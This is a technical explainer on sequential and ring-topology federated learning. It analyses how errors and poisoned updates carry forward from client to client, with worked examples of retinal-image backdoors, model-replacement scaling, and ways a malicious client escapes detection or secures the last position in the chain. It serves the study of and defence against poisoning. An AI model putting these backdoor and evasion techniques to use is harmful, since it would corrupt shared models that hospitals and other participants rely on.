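# Sequential and Ring-Topology Collaborative Training: How Errors and Malicious Updates Spread from Client to Client

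## How a model is trained by passing it from client to client

Sequential training lets several organisations or devices train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. One participant trains the model on its own records and sends the result to the next, which continues the training, until everyone has had a turn. This is a form of federated learning, in which participants exchange only models or changes to models. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name. Much of the work on sequential training comes from medicine, where law and ethics often keep patient records inside the hospital that collected them. If one participant damages the model, by accident or on purpose, all later participants build on the damaged version.

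Suppose five hospitals want a classifier that sorts photographs of the retina into healthy and diseased. Each hospital has thousands of labelled photographs, too few to train a good model alone, and none may send its photographs outside the hospital. Each hospital is a client, meaning a participant that trains the shared model on its own data. *Relay learning* describes a similar deployment, in which five medical institutions together trained a model to find the midline of the brain in medical images.

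A classifier of this kind consists of a long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed recipe for combining those numbers with the pixels of a photograph to reach a verdict. Training changes the numbers. The hospital's computer runs a batch of labelled photographs through the model, measures how wrong the verdicts are (the loss), and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step against it, over and over:

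$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla F(w)$$

Here $w$ is the weights, $F$ is the loss on the hospital's data, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through all of a hospital's photographs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. It may also need to include the state of the optimiser, the program that computes the steps, because some optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and training cannot resume exactly without them.

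### The hand-over

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Sequential Federated Learning for Non-IID Data by Enhancing Local Model Diversity*, set out the sequential procedure in steps. For the five hospitals it runs like this:

1. The hospitals settle an order, for instance by drawing lots.
2. Hospital 1 starts from random weights or, in a later round, from the model that the previous round produced.
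3. Hospital 1 trains that model on its own photographs for an agreed number of epochs.
4. Hospital 1 sends the resulting weights to Hospital 2. This is the hand-over.
5. Hospital 2 loads those weights, trains them further and hands over to Hospital 3, and so on down the line. Whatever Hospital 5 ends up with is the shared model.

Write $T_i(w)$ for the weights that hospital $i$ produces when it starts from $w$. One round of sequential training then turns the old model $w_t$ into

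$$w_{t+1} = T_5(T_4(T_3(T_2(T_1(w_t)))))$$

The method's most important feature is that each client's update depends on all the training before it. Li and Lyu (2023), in *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, observe that randomness in one client's training affects that client's update and every later one. Errors in a client's training carry forward in the same way.

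The setup can be very simple. In *Distributed deep learning for robust multi-site segmentation of CT imaging* (2019), the National Institutes of Health and Vanderbilt University Medical Center shared a single directory on a third server. Identical scripts at the two sites loaded the model weights from that directory, trained them and saved them back. Neither site gave the other access to its data.

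### One pass, many cycles, or a random route

In the simplest scheme, each hospital trains the model once. The literature has at least three names for this: single weight transfer, institutional incremental learning and, more recently, one-shot sequential training. Chang, Balachandar and colleagues (2017), in *Institutionally Distributed Deep Learning Networks*, tested it on retinal photographs much like those in the example. They divided 6,000 patients among four simulated institutions, with healthy and diseased eyes equally common, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Models trained at one institution alone averaged 56.3 per cent accuracy on new photographs. In the single pass, each institution trained the model until its error on photographs set aside for checking (the validation loss) stopped improving, then sent it on. The resulting model scored 68.1 per cent, compared with 78.7 per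 cent for a model trained on the pooled data.

Passing the model round more than once closed most of the remaining gap. In cyclical weight transfer, or cyclic training, each institution trains the model for a small, fixed number of epochs and passes it on, and the last institution returns it to the first. Chang and colleagues tried visits of one to twenty epochs and got average accuracies of 75.9 to 77.8 per cent, with shorter visits tending to do slightly better. The method can be used with many clients. *HarmonyTM*, which calls its version a travelling model, simulated 83 medical centres on one computer. Twenty-one of the centres had fewer than five datasets each. The model completed 30 cycles, with one epoch at each centre per cycle and a new order every time.

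One-shot methods are instead designed to get more out of a single pass. The model follows the same route as in institutional incremental learning, but each client trains differently before passing it on. In the method of Wang and colleagues, each client trains several models in succession, using one loss term that pushes them apart from one another and another that keeps them close to the model it received. It then averages them into a single set of weights for the next client.

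A randomly routed model has no fixed order and no rounds. Chen, Parag and colleagues (2025), in *Random Walk Learning and the Pac-Man Attack*, describe a network in which each client can reach only its neighbours. The client that currently holds the model takes a gradient step,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t\,\hat g_{v_t}(x_t)$$

and forwards the result to a neighbour drawn at random. In this formula $v_t$ is the client that the model visits at time $t$, $\hat g_{v_t}$ is the gradient computed there and $\gamma_t$ is the step size. The designers can set the forwarding probabilities so that, over a long run, every client receives a chosen share of the visits. Several copies of the model may wander through the network at once.

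### Averaging instead of passing on

The standard alternative is parallel training. A server sends the same model to all five hospitals, they train their copies at the same time, and the server combines the results. McMahan and colleagues called their version federated averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

$K$ is the number of clients, $n_k$ the number of examples at client $k$, $n$ the total, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ the weights that client $k$ sends back, which in the notation above is $T_k(w_t)$. If a hospital has 4,000 of the group's 10,000 photographs, its weights are multiplied by 0.4 in the average. Averaging two neural networks weight by weight does not always produce a usable model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, the result was worse than either model. When the two had started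 from the same weights, the average was better than either, which is why every round begins with a common model.

If Hospital 3 produces a faulty model, parallel training averages it with four others. In the chain, Hospitals 4 and 5 build on the faulty model, and only their own training can dilute the error. Errors also spread in parallel training, because all five hospitals start the next round from the slightly degraded average.

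In *Multi-Institutional Deep Learning Modeling Without Sharing Patient Data*, Sheller, Reina and colleagues (2018) compared the schemes on outlining brain tumours. They used the real division of the scans among ten institutions, of which the largest contributed 70 patients and the smallest three. They measured the overlap between the model's outline and the experts' with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1. A single pass scored 0.803 on average, cyclic training 0.82, federated averaging 0.852 and pooled data 0.862. The cyclic figure is a mean over all cycles, and the best cycles did as well as federated averaging. But to find them, the institutions would have had to send the model round for testing after every cycle. Scores also varied widely from one cycle to the next, probably in part because of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a model trains on new data.

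Some schemes combine passing the model between clients with averaging. *Initialization Is Critical* (2026), a paper on forecasting electricity demand, passes the model along a randomly ordered chain and then averages every client's model so that the last client does not dominate the result. *FedSR* (Huang, Ye and Kang, 2024) groups nearby devices into small chains, and a central server averages the chains' results.

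In a ring, each client receives from one neighbour and sends to another, with the last client connected to the first. Papers often use the term for designs that send different things around the ring. In cyclic training, clients pass along a whole model, and each one changes it. In ring all-reduce, clients train in parallel and pass along partial sums of their updates, so every client gets the same total without a server. Some designs circulate complete models until each client has a copy of all of them, and then average them. An error in a partial sum behaves quite differently from an error in a model that the next client is about to train.

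### Why anyone would choose a chain

Federated averaging needs a party to average the clients' models, and the clients may not agree on who that should be. *A Trust-Network-Based Federated Learning Framework for Multi-Center Aging Clock Prediction* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for medical centres that want to estimate biological age from molecular measurements. A centre may be willing to send its model to one partner but not another, permission may run in only one direction, and no single party is trusted by all the centres. The model therefore passes from centre to centre along a path of permitted transfers. Its prediction errors were comparable to those of federated averaging, but the comparison used random orders that visited every centre once, so it tests training along a chain more than it tests training over a sparse trust network.

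"No server" usually means no aggregation server, which is a party that receives all the participants' separate updates and decides how to combine them. Systems described this way can still use a server for other tasks. The shared directory in the 2019 study was on a server. In *Exploring Federated Learning for Thermal Urban Feature Segmentation*, Duda, Alibabaei and colleagues (2025) trained a model on drone images from Munich and Karlsruhe, and the administrative part of their system also ran on a server.

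The second advantage is that sequential training needs less communication, at least for a single pass. Five hospitals need four hand-overs to produce the final model, plus the messages that distribute it afterwards. Federated averaging needs ten transfers in every round, five down and five up. Cyclic training needs only five per cycle, but the advantage disappears if the hospitals also test the model after each cycle, since each of them must then receive it one extra time. On that basis, Sheller and colleagues judged that the cyclic scheme requires more communication. Cyclic training is also slower, because each client must wait while the others train. With two clients, Duda and colleagues measured about 1,950 seconds for decentralised cyclic training and about 950 for swarm learning, in which the clients train simultaneously and one of them does the averaging.

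The third reason, tolerance of uneven data, is the least settled. Hospitals differ in their patients, cameras and labelling habits, and averaging can work less well when each copy of the model adapts too closely to its own hospital's data. Li and Lyu proved a better guarantee, measured in training rounds, for sequential training than for parallel training. Huang and colleagues passed a model round ten devices and compared this method with federated averaging on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. When every device held similar data, the ring reached 81.2 per cent accuracy and averaging reached 80.6. When the data were very dissimilar, the figures were 76.8 and 68.6 per cent.

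The medical results point the other way. Averaging did better in the tumour study, where patients were divided very unevenly, and *A comparative study of federated learning methods for COVID-19 detection* criticises cyclic training for coping poorly with differences between clients' data and labels. Duda and colleagues found that, with two unequal clients, the model did better when it trained on the small Karlsruhe set before the large Munich set. With five clients of similar size, they found no significant difference between the workflows. It seems that a chain can handle uneven data well, depending on the kind of unevenness and the order of the clients.

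### What can go wrong at a client

Some damage is accidental. Suppose that an export script at Hospital 3 swaps the labels "healthy" and "diseased". The hospital then trains as agreed, but hands over a model that has learned the labels backwards. A failing memory chip or an interrupted save may also leave some weights with absurd values. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, list crashes, computation errors, stalled processes and biased samples of data among the failures to expect when many machines share the work. Computer scientists call completely arbitrary behaviour Byzantine, whatever its cause. The term "malicious client" is narrower and covers only a client that departs from the agreed training on purpose.

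Deliberate attacks are called poisoning, and they differ in what the attacker changes. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples and then trains normally. The crudest form is label flipping, which in a two-class problem produces the same swap as the faulty script. Others may notice wrong labels in a poisoned public dataset, but *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that attackers in federated learning don't face this risk, because nobody else sees their data.

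In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training process or edits the weights directly. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review that tests 15 attacks against 17 defences, describes simple versions such as sending random noise or reversing the sign of the gradient so that each step makes the model worse. Most model poisoning attacks are untargeted, meaning they aim to ruin the model's performance in general.

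A targeted attack is meant to cause one particular error. Its best-known form is the backdoor, a behaviour trained into the model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, Hospital 3 could paste a small white square into the corner of some of its photographs of diseased eyes, relabel them as healthy, and mix them with its ordinary training data. The model learns to classify normal photographs correctly but to label any photograph with the square as healthy.

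In federated averaging, a malicious client has to overcome the other clients' contributions, and one known attack does this by enlarging the client's update in proportion to the number of participants. With five hospitals of equal size, the factor would be about five, and an update that large is conspicuous. A malicious client in a chain doesn't need to enlarge its update, because the weights it passes on are the current model and aren't averaged with anyone else's.

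A client can also fail to pass the model on. If only one copy is circulating, the model is lost when the client holding it crashes, loses its connection or keeps it. This stops the training but doesn't corrupt the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues study a malicious client of this kind, which they call Pac-Man. It is hard to tell from a healthy client because it destroys arriving models only some of the time and answers the network's routine checks normally.

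### Measuring the damage

Experiments on poisoning often report clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. A drop in clean accuracy reveals untargeted attacks and most accidental errors. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker wanted. To measure it for the retinal backdoor, testers would add the white square to photographs of diseased eyes and count how often the model classifies them as healthy.

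If a model classifies 930 of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly and labels 380 of 400 triggered ones "healthy", its clean accuracy is 93 per cent and its attack success rate is 95 per cent. A hospital that checks only clean accuracy would conclude that the model is good. The attack success rate has to be compared with a baseline, because even a model without a backdoor misses some diseased eyes. If such a model labels 20 of the 400 triggered photographs "healthy", the baseline is 5 per cent, and an attack success rate of 5 per cent is not evidence of a backdoor.

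### Why the usual defence needs company

Parallel training has a well-developed defence against bad updates, which is to replace the plain average with a rule that outliers cannot shift far. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single client that knows the other updates can make the plain average equal any vector it chooses. If five hospitals propose 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 50 for the same weight, the mean is about 10, but the median is 0.12.

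The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses it together with the trimmed mean, which discards a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and selects the update with the smallest total. For $n$ clients of which $f$ may be faulty, their proof requires $n > 2f + 2$, so five hospitals can tolerate one bad client. The proof also assumes that honest updates differ only by chance, which may not be true for hospitals with very different patients.

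All these rules identify a bad update by its distance from the others, so they need several updates that started from the same weights. A hospital in a chain receives one model and has no second version from the same starting weights to compare it with.

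## How one client's error carries into later training

A client in a chain cannot check the weights it receives, so the damage to the final model depends on how later training changes any error in them. A short calculation shows which small errors persist.

### Following an error from step to step

We can define contamination by comparing two hypothetical runs of the same chain, with the same hospitals, order and batches of photographs. The runs are identical until step $j$, when Hospital 3 in the second run adds an error $e_j$ to the weights. From then on, the contamination is the difference between the two runs' weights.

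Suppose also that one set of weights, $w^*$, minimises every hospital's loss. Near $w^*$, the gradient at step $i$ is approximately $H_i(w-w^*)$. The matrix $H_i$, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the loss of whichever hospital is training at that step. It measures curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Putting this gradient into the formula for gradient descent gives

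$$w_i - w^* \approx (I-\eta H_i)(w_{i-1}-w^*)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Both runs follow this rule, so subtracting one from the other removes $w^*$ and leaves only the error. Every later training step multiplies it by one more factor:

$$e_n \approx (I-\eta H_n)(I-\eta H_{n-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{j+1})\,e_j$$

In a direction where every later hospital's loss has curvature $h$, each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta h$. When $h is large, a small change in the weights along that direction changes the loss a lot, and when $h$ is zero, the loss stays the same however far the weights move. The table shows how much of the error remains when the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1 and each client takes ten steps.

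| Curvature | After 1 honest client | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.5% | practically nothing |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Later training corrects an error only if the error affects the loss on later clients' data. If Hospital 3 swaps the labels "healthy" and "diseased", the model misclassifies ordinary photographs. Hospitals 4 and 5 have thousands of photographs that contradict this error, so their gradients push strongly against it. A backdoor that changes only the model's response to a small white square can outlast their honest training, because none of their photographs contain the square and the backdoor therefore doesn't affect their losses.

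For neural networks the formula is only a local approximation. The curvature changes as the weights move, and in some directions it is negative, which makes errors grow. At a curvature of −0.01, an error would be 5 per cent larger after five clients. Errors also grow where the curvature is above 20, because a step with a learning rate of 0.1 then overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it started. A large error, such as a weight that a hardware fault has changed to an extreme value, may put the model far outside the region where the approximation holds. With optimisers that keep running averages of past gradients, errors follow a more complicated rule. The table is therefore a guide to which kinds of error last, but it is unreliable for predicting how long a particular error will take to fade.

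### An exact case

In linear regression, where the model's prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs, the calculation is exact. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, study a learner that receives one dataset after another and trains on each until it fits perfectly. They assume that some $w^*$ fits all the datasets at once. If $X$ is the matrix of inputs in the current dataset and $X^+$ its pseudoinverse, then

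$$w_t-w^* = P\,(w_{t-1}-w^*),\qquad P = I-X^+X$$

The matrix $P$ is a projection. It deletes the part of the error that changes the model's predictions on the current data and leaves the rest exactly as it was. It is what the product of many factors $(I-\eta H)$ approaches when one client trains for a very long time. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from $w^*$ falls by exactly the square of the distance that the model moves:

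$$\|w_t-w^*\|^2 = \|w_{t-1}-w^*\|^2-\|w_t-w_{t-1}\|^2$$

A client whose data the model already fits doesn't move the weights, and so repairs nothing.

Suppose a model has two weights whose errors are 3 and 4, a distance of 5 from $w^*$. Client A's data determine only the first weight, so after A trains, the errors are 0 and 4. Client B's data determine only the sum of the two weights, so B must bring the sum of the errors to zero. Gradient descent does this by the shortest route, which leaves errors of −2 and 2. The distance has fallen to 2.8, but the first weight, which A had set correctly, is wrong again, and A's loss has risen. B trained properly, but its update spread an error that A's data could not correct over both weights. If the two clients keep taking turns, each full cycle halves the remaining errors. An error in a third weight that neither client's data involve would never be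 corrected.

### Compared with averaging

Federated averaging shrinks a client's error before training continues. If one of $n$ equally weighted clients returns weights containing an error $e$, the average contains $e/n$. With five hospitals, that is 20 per cent of the original error, unless the faulty hospital has enlarged its update to compensate. In a chain, the next client starts training from weights that contain the full error.

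How much of the error survives further training depends on the curvature. Suppose all five hospitals then train honestly for one more round, with the same learning rate and ten steps each. Where the curvature is 1, averaging leaves 7 per cent of the original error, because each copy of the model gets only ten more steps, while the chain leaves 0.5 per cent, because its single model gets fifty. Where the curvature is zero, averaging leaves 20 per cent and the chain leaves 100 per cent, and further rounds don't change either figure. A chain can therefore repair errors that show up in everyone's data faster than averaging does, but it is much worse at containing errors that don't show up there.

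Averaging helps less against a client that adds the same error in every round. At a curvature of 0.01, the error builds up to about 20 times what the client adds each round, both in the chain and under averaging. Averaging reduces each contribution to a fifth of its size, but the shared model also gets only a fifth as many corrective steps per round.

The effect of an error also depends on the client's position in the chain. In a single pass, four hospitals train after Hospital 1 and none after Hospital 5, so no later training can change an error at Hospital 5 before the model is finished.

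### Honest learning fades in the same way

The formula applies equally to harmful and useful changes to the weights. Suppose Hospital 1 has taught the model to recognise a rare condition, and the later hospitals have no patients with it. Their training may leave that knowledge intact or overwrite it while fitting something else, as B's training did to A's weight. Overwriting useful knowledge in this way is called catastrophic forgetting.

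In Sheller and colleagues' brain-tumour study, the model's score on the first institution's training scans peaked just after that institution's turn in cyclic training, then fell while the others trained. The score held steady under federated averaging. They also divided the patients at random among 4 to 32 simulated institutions of similar size and measured Dice scores on patients held back for testing. The baseline is again the pooled-data score of 0.862.

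| Institutions | Patients at each (average) | Single pass | Cyclic | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.5 | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.862 |
| 8 | 22.2 | 0.823 | 0.839 | 0.865 |
| 16 | 11.1 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.863 |
| 32 | 5.6 | 0.701 | 0.809 | 0.857 |

Because the patients were divided randomly, the institutions' datasets differed only by chance, but with fewer than six patients each, those differences could be large. In the single pass, each institution trained until eight epochs had brought no improvement on its own validation scans. Scans from so few patients don't show reliably when to stop, and some of the collapse at 32 institutions probably comes from fitting each small dataset too closely.

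Chang and colleagues got a much better result with many small clients. In a further test on retinal photographs, they divided 6,000 patients among 20 simulated institutions instead of four and passed the model on after every epoch. A model trained at one institution reached 49.8 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose as more institutions joined the cycle, reaching 78.7 per cent with all 20, the same as training on the pooled data. Each institution had 300 patients, 50 times as many as in Sheller's smallest case, and all had the same share of diseased eyes. Clients this similar constrain the model in nearly the same directions, so training at one largely reinforces what the model learned at the others. Chang and colleagues list the institutions' equal size and similar data as a limitation of their study.

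Uneven data make the swings far larger. In *SFedKD*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) passed a model through ten clients ten times, for 100 visits in total. When the clients' data were very uneven, accuracy on individual image classes rose and fell sharply from one client to the next. The model did best on a client's data just after training there, then lost much of that accuracy at the next client. Their measure of forgetting rose as the data became more uneven.

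### A remedy that also protects errors

One way to reduce forgetting is to make important weights harder to change. Song, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Cyclical Weight Consolidation*, add a penalty to the loss that each client minimises:

$$\mathcal L'_k=\mathcal L_k+\sigma\sum_i C_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{prev}})^2$$

Here $\mathcal L_k$ is client $k$'s ordinary loss, $\theta_i$ is a model weight, and $\theta_i^{\text{prev}}$ is that weight's value when the client received the model. $C_i$ estimates how much the weight matters to the clients that have already trained, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, each client adds its own importance estimates to $C$. At the start of each new round, the method multiplies $C$ by a number below 1 so that older estimates count for less over time.

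Song and colleagues tested this with four clients on MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and images of skin lesions. A lower value of the parameter $\alpha$ means that each class of image is spread less evenly across the clients. The figures are accuracy percentages, and those for skin lesions give every class equal weight.

| Data | Federated averaging | Plain cyclic training | With the penalty |
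|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, $\alpha=0.01$ | 93.6 | 85.5 | 98.0 |
| Photographs, $\alpha=0.01$ | 33.4 | 24.9 | 42.0 |
| Photographs, $\alpha=1$ | 49.4 | 47.4 | 50.5 |
| Skin lesions, $\alpha=0.1$ | 39.3 | 34.7 | 45.7 |

These are the best scores from any round, which favours plain cyclic training because its accuracy swings the most. The penalised version was also much faster. On the least even division of the digits, it reached 75 per cent accuracy in six rounds, while plain cyclic training needed 37. When each client trained for eight epochs per visit instead of one, the penalised version needed three rounds and the plain version needed 39. On the photographs, a penalty size of $\sigma = 10$ worked best of the values tried. At 100, the swings disappeared, but the model settled at a lower accuracy because it could no longer learn enough from each new client.

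The gains have not carried over to a larger setting. Xu and colleagues retested the method with 100 clients, choosing ten at random in each round. It reached 55.2 per cent on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 photographs, against 54.7 for plain sequential training, but only 59.1 per cent on skin lesions, against 62.9. The skin lesion results varied considerably between runs. Xu and colleagues suggest that importance estimates from different clients conflict. The sampling may matter too, since each client trains in only one round in ten on average and so has few chances to restore what the model has lost.

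SFedKD keeps several clients' models from the previous round as "teachers". Each client trains the model on its own data and also trains it to imitate the teachers' predictions on those data, a technique called knowledge distillation. To limit forgetting, SFedKD gives more weight to teachers that trained on a different mix of classes when the model learns how to rank the wrong answers. With five teachers, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 task rose to 61.6 per cent.

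Neither group tested faulty or malicious clients, and both remedies could make contamination worse. The penalty holds the model close to the weights that arrived, including any error in them. In a direction where a client's own loss has curvature $h$, training to the minimum of the penalised loss leaves a fraction

$$\frac{2\sigma C}{h+2\sigma C}$$

of the error. Without the penalty the same training would remove all of it, provided that $h$ is above zero. If $2\sigma C$ equals $h$, half survives each client. A malicious client also computes its own importance estimates, so it could report high values for exactly the weights it has altered. In SFedKD, the server chooses teachers by the mix of classes in their data and doesn't check how good their models are. A damaged model can therefore return as a teacher in the next round, even if honest clients have since repaired the copy in the chain.

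### Why a chain can still learn faster

Given all this forgetting, it may seem odd that sequential training has the better theoretical guarantee on uneven data. Li and Lyu (2025), in *Sharp Bounds for Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, extend the guarantee that they first proved in 2023. In their setting, $M$ clients train in a new random order in every round, with $K$ steps each, for $R$ rounds. When every client's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction, the model's expected excess loss over the best possible is at most of the order of

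$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu MKR}+\frac{L\sigma^2}{\mu^2MKR^2}+\frac{L\zeta_*^2}{\mu^2MR^2}+\mu D^2e^{-\mu R/L}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the random noise in the gradients (not the penalty strength above), $L$ is the greatest curvature, and $D$ is the distance between the starting weights and the best ones. The unevenness of the data is represented by $\zeta_*$, which measures how strongly the clients' gradients disagree at the best shared weights. The bound for parallel training is the same except that the second and third terms lack $M$. Sequential training therefore reduces the third term, which reflects uneven data, by a factor equal to the number of clients.

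The proof uses the same approximation as the error calculation above. Li and Lyu split a round's total movement into a useful part, which follows the gradient of the average loss, and a harmful part, which is made up of each client's curvature times the distance the model has already moved when that client's steps begin to count. The harmful part is smaller in a chain because a chain of $M$ clients can use steps $1/M$ the size and still move the model as far per round as parallel training. Each client then pulls the model only $1/M$ as far towards its own data. In random order these pulls partly cancel, as in a random walk, so after $M$ clients the total is about $\sqrt M$ times one pull, not $M$ times. The unwanted movement is therefore $1/\sqrt M$ of its size in parallel training, and the bound contains its square, which gives the factor of $1/M$. With 100 clients, the movement is a tenth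 as large and its contribution to the bound is a hundredth as large.

The 2025 paper also proves lower bounds. For convex losses and a large number of rounds, these match the upper bounds, so the guarantee is nearly the best possible in that case. Parallel training can have the better bound when clients' data are almost identical. All the comparisons are by number of rounds at equal total computation, not by elapsed time.

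Li and Lyu divided CIFAR-10 among 500 clients and trained with ten of them per round. When each client had images of only one class, sequential training reached 81.1 per cent accuracy on new images and parallel training reached 73.8 per cent. With five classes per client, sequential training reached 84.7 per cent and parallel training reached 83.5 per cent.

Differences in set-up probably explain part of the conflict between this result and the tumour study, though nobody has rerun the tumour study with a tuned learning rate to find out. Li and Lyu tuned the rate separately for each method. Sheller and colleagues used the same rate for all of them, and note that averaging makes the effective rate of federated training lower. Their cyclic model was in effect taking much larger steps per round and, according to the theory, larger steps let each client pull the model further from what it learned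 from the others. They also evaluated the model after each cycle, whereas the bounds for convex losses apply to a weighted average of the models from all the rounds, which smooths out the swings.

Li and Lyu's guarantee assumes that every client is honest, meaning that its gradients are correct, on average, for its own loss. This excludes the case where client 3 adds an error to the weights, reverses its gradient or hands over a different model. If client 3 does so once and all the clients are honest from then on, the theorem applies again with the contaminated model as its starting point, and the only effect of the error is to increase $D$. The theorem does not cover a client that deviates in every round.

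A hospital with poisoned data, such as swapped labels, still meets every condition on honest gradients if it otherwise trains as agreed. Its mistaken loss is then included in the average that training is guaranteed to minimise, so the model is guaranteed to converge to the wrong target.

Strong convexity also rules out the errors that matter most here, because if every loss curves upwards in every direction, every error eventually shrinks. Li and Lyu's bound for general convex losses allows flat directions, but it limits the loss, not the distance from $w^*$. A model can satisfy the bound while carrying an error that none of the clients' data reveal.

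### The order of the clients

The factor of $1/M$ depends on random order. Li, Lyu and Liu (2025), in *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations*, measure the quality of an order by its order error. They add up the differences between each client's gradient and the average gradient, in sequence, and record the largest size the running total reaches. If all the clients whose gradients differ from the average in one direction come first, the total can grow in proportion to the number of clients, $N$. It grows roughly as $\sqrt N$ in a random order and stays about constant in a well-chosen one. For 100 clients, the three totals would be roughly 100, 10 and 1. One ordering method, GraB, uses the gradients from one round to balance the order of the next.

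A fixed order also favours some clients over others. In split federated learning, clients hold the first layers of a network and a server holds the rest. *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained this way is most accurate on the class that dominates the data processed last. *Initialization Is Critical* cites the same kind of bias as its reason for drawing a new order in every round. But the effect isn't always visible. With five similar clients, Duda and colleagues found that random and fixed orders performed about equally well.

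Recent theory shows that random order alone can limit forgetting. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) analyse the linear regression setting described above, in which one solution fits every client's data. They define forgetting as the average rise in loss on earlier datasets and prove that, in random order, it falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$ after $k$ datasets. This holds even if no dataset is repeated, so a long single pass need not cause catastrophic forgetting. Tsipory and colleagues cite a faster rate of $1/\sqrt k$, and *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) improves it to $1/k$. For 10,000 datasets, ignoring constants, the three bounds are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001.

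No worst-case bound on forgetting can be much better than $1/k$. For $T$ clients in a fixed cycle, the worst case is at least of order $T^2/k$, which for ten clients is about a hundred times as much forgetting. These results bound the loss on the clients' training data, so they too allow errors in flat directions. A client with swapped labels also violates their central assumption that a single set of weights can fit every client's data.

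One way to choose the order of clients is to send the model next to the client that would move it furthest, because the squared error falls by the square of the distance the model moves. Tsipory and colleagues found that this rule, and a simpler one that picks the client with the highest current loss, reduced the average loss faster than random order on both artificial data and image classification. But they also constructed sets of clients for which a single pass in such an order leaves a substantial loss, however many clients take part. Allowing repeat visits or mixing the rule with random choices removes this problem.

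If clients report their own losses, rules of this kind also give a malicious client some control over its place in the chain. A client that always reports a loss of zero will come last in a single pass, so no honest client will train after it.

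## Backdoors planted by one client in the chain

The client that trains last in a chain controls what the finished model contains, because no other client trains after it. A malicious client earlier in the chain has less control, but still far more than a single client has when client updates are averaged. It can replace the whole shared model in one hand-over, and it only has to change the model enough to plant the backdoor.

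### Replacing the model

Let $G$ be the shared model at the start of a round and $P$ the model that an attacker wants everyone to have. Suppose that $n$ clients of equal weight take part in averaging, and that the honest ones return models close to $G$. If the attacker submits $P$, the average moves only $1/n$ of the way from $G$ to $P$. To move it the whole way, the attacker must submit

$$n(P-G)+G$$

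This technique is called model replacement. According to *RAB²-DEF* (2024), it is often used with backdoors because it stops honest clients' updates from diluting the backdoors. Suppose ten clients take part and one weight is 1.0 in $G$ and 1.2 in $P$.

| Scheme | Attacker sends | Weight in the resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, ordinary submission | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| Averaging, model replacement | 3.0 | 1.2 |
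| Chain | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The formula is an approximation. *Beyond Traditional Threats*, a 2024 study by Liu, Zhang and colleagues of how long backdoors last, also gives the exact version, which subtracts the changes that the other clients make in the same round. An attacker usually can't see those changes and has to assume that they are small, which is a poor assumption early in training. If the nine honest clients have all moved the weight to 0.9, a submission of 3.0 brings the average to 1.11, which is only about half of the intended change. In a chain, the attacker doesn't have to guess, because it receives $G$, trains until it has $P$, and passes $P$ to the next client.

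The attack is also harder to detect in a chain than under averaging. Under averaging, 3.0 is an obvious outlier beside nine values of about 1.0. In the chain, the weight has moved by only 0.2, and an honest client with unusual data might move it just as far. The next client has no simultaneous updates to compare it with. In cyclic training, that client could compare the arriving model with the one it passed on a cycle earlier, but the difference combines the changes made by every client in between.

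Peer-to-peer averaging lies between the two schemes. Each client keeps its own model and averages it with updates from its neighbours, without a server. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar et al., 2023) studied networks of 30 to 100 clients. Attackers who controlled a well-connected 5 per cent of the clients could plant a backdoor without lowering the model's accuracy. Networks in which a few hubs have many neighbours were the most vulnerable. The backdoor grew stronger when the attackers also disrupted the network to stop some honest updates from arriving, because fewer honest updates then diluted the malicious ones. A chain is the extreme case, because no honest update is averaged in at the hand-over.

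Syros and colleagues defend against the attack by giving each client's own model more weight than its neighbours' updates and capping the size of those updates more tightly. A client in a plain chain can't do the same, because its only model is the one it receives.

### A hundred cycles with one attacker

Nuding (2020) tested backdoors in cyclic training in a master's thesis at TU Wien, *Federated Machine Learning*, and knew of no earlier paper that had done so. Nuding and Mayer (2022) compared sequential and parallel training again in a workshop paper, *Data Poisoning in Sequential and Parallel Federated Learning*. The figures below come from the thesis, which describes each experiment separately.

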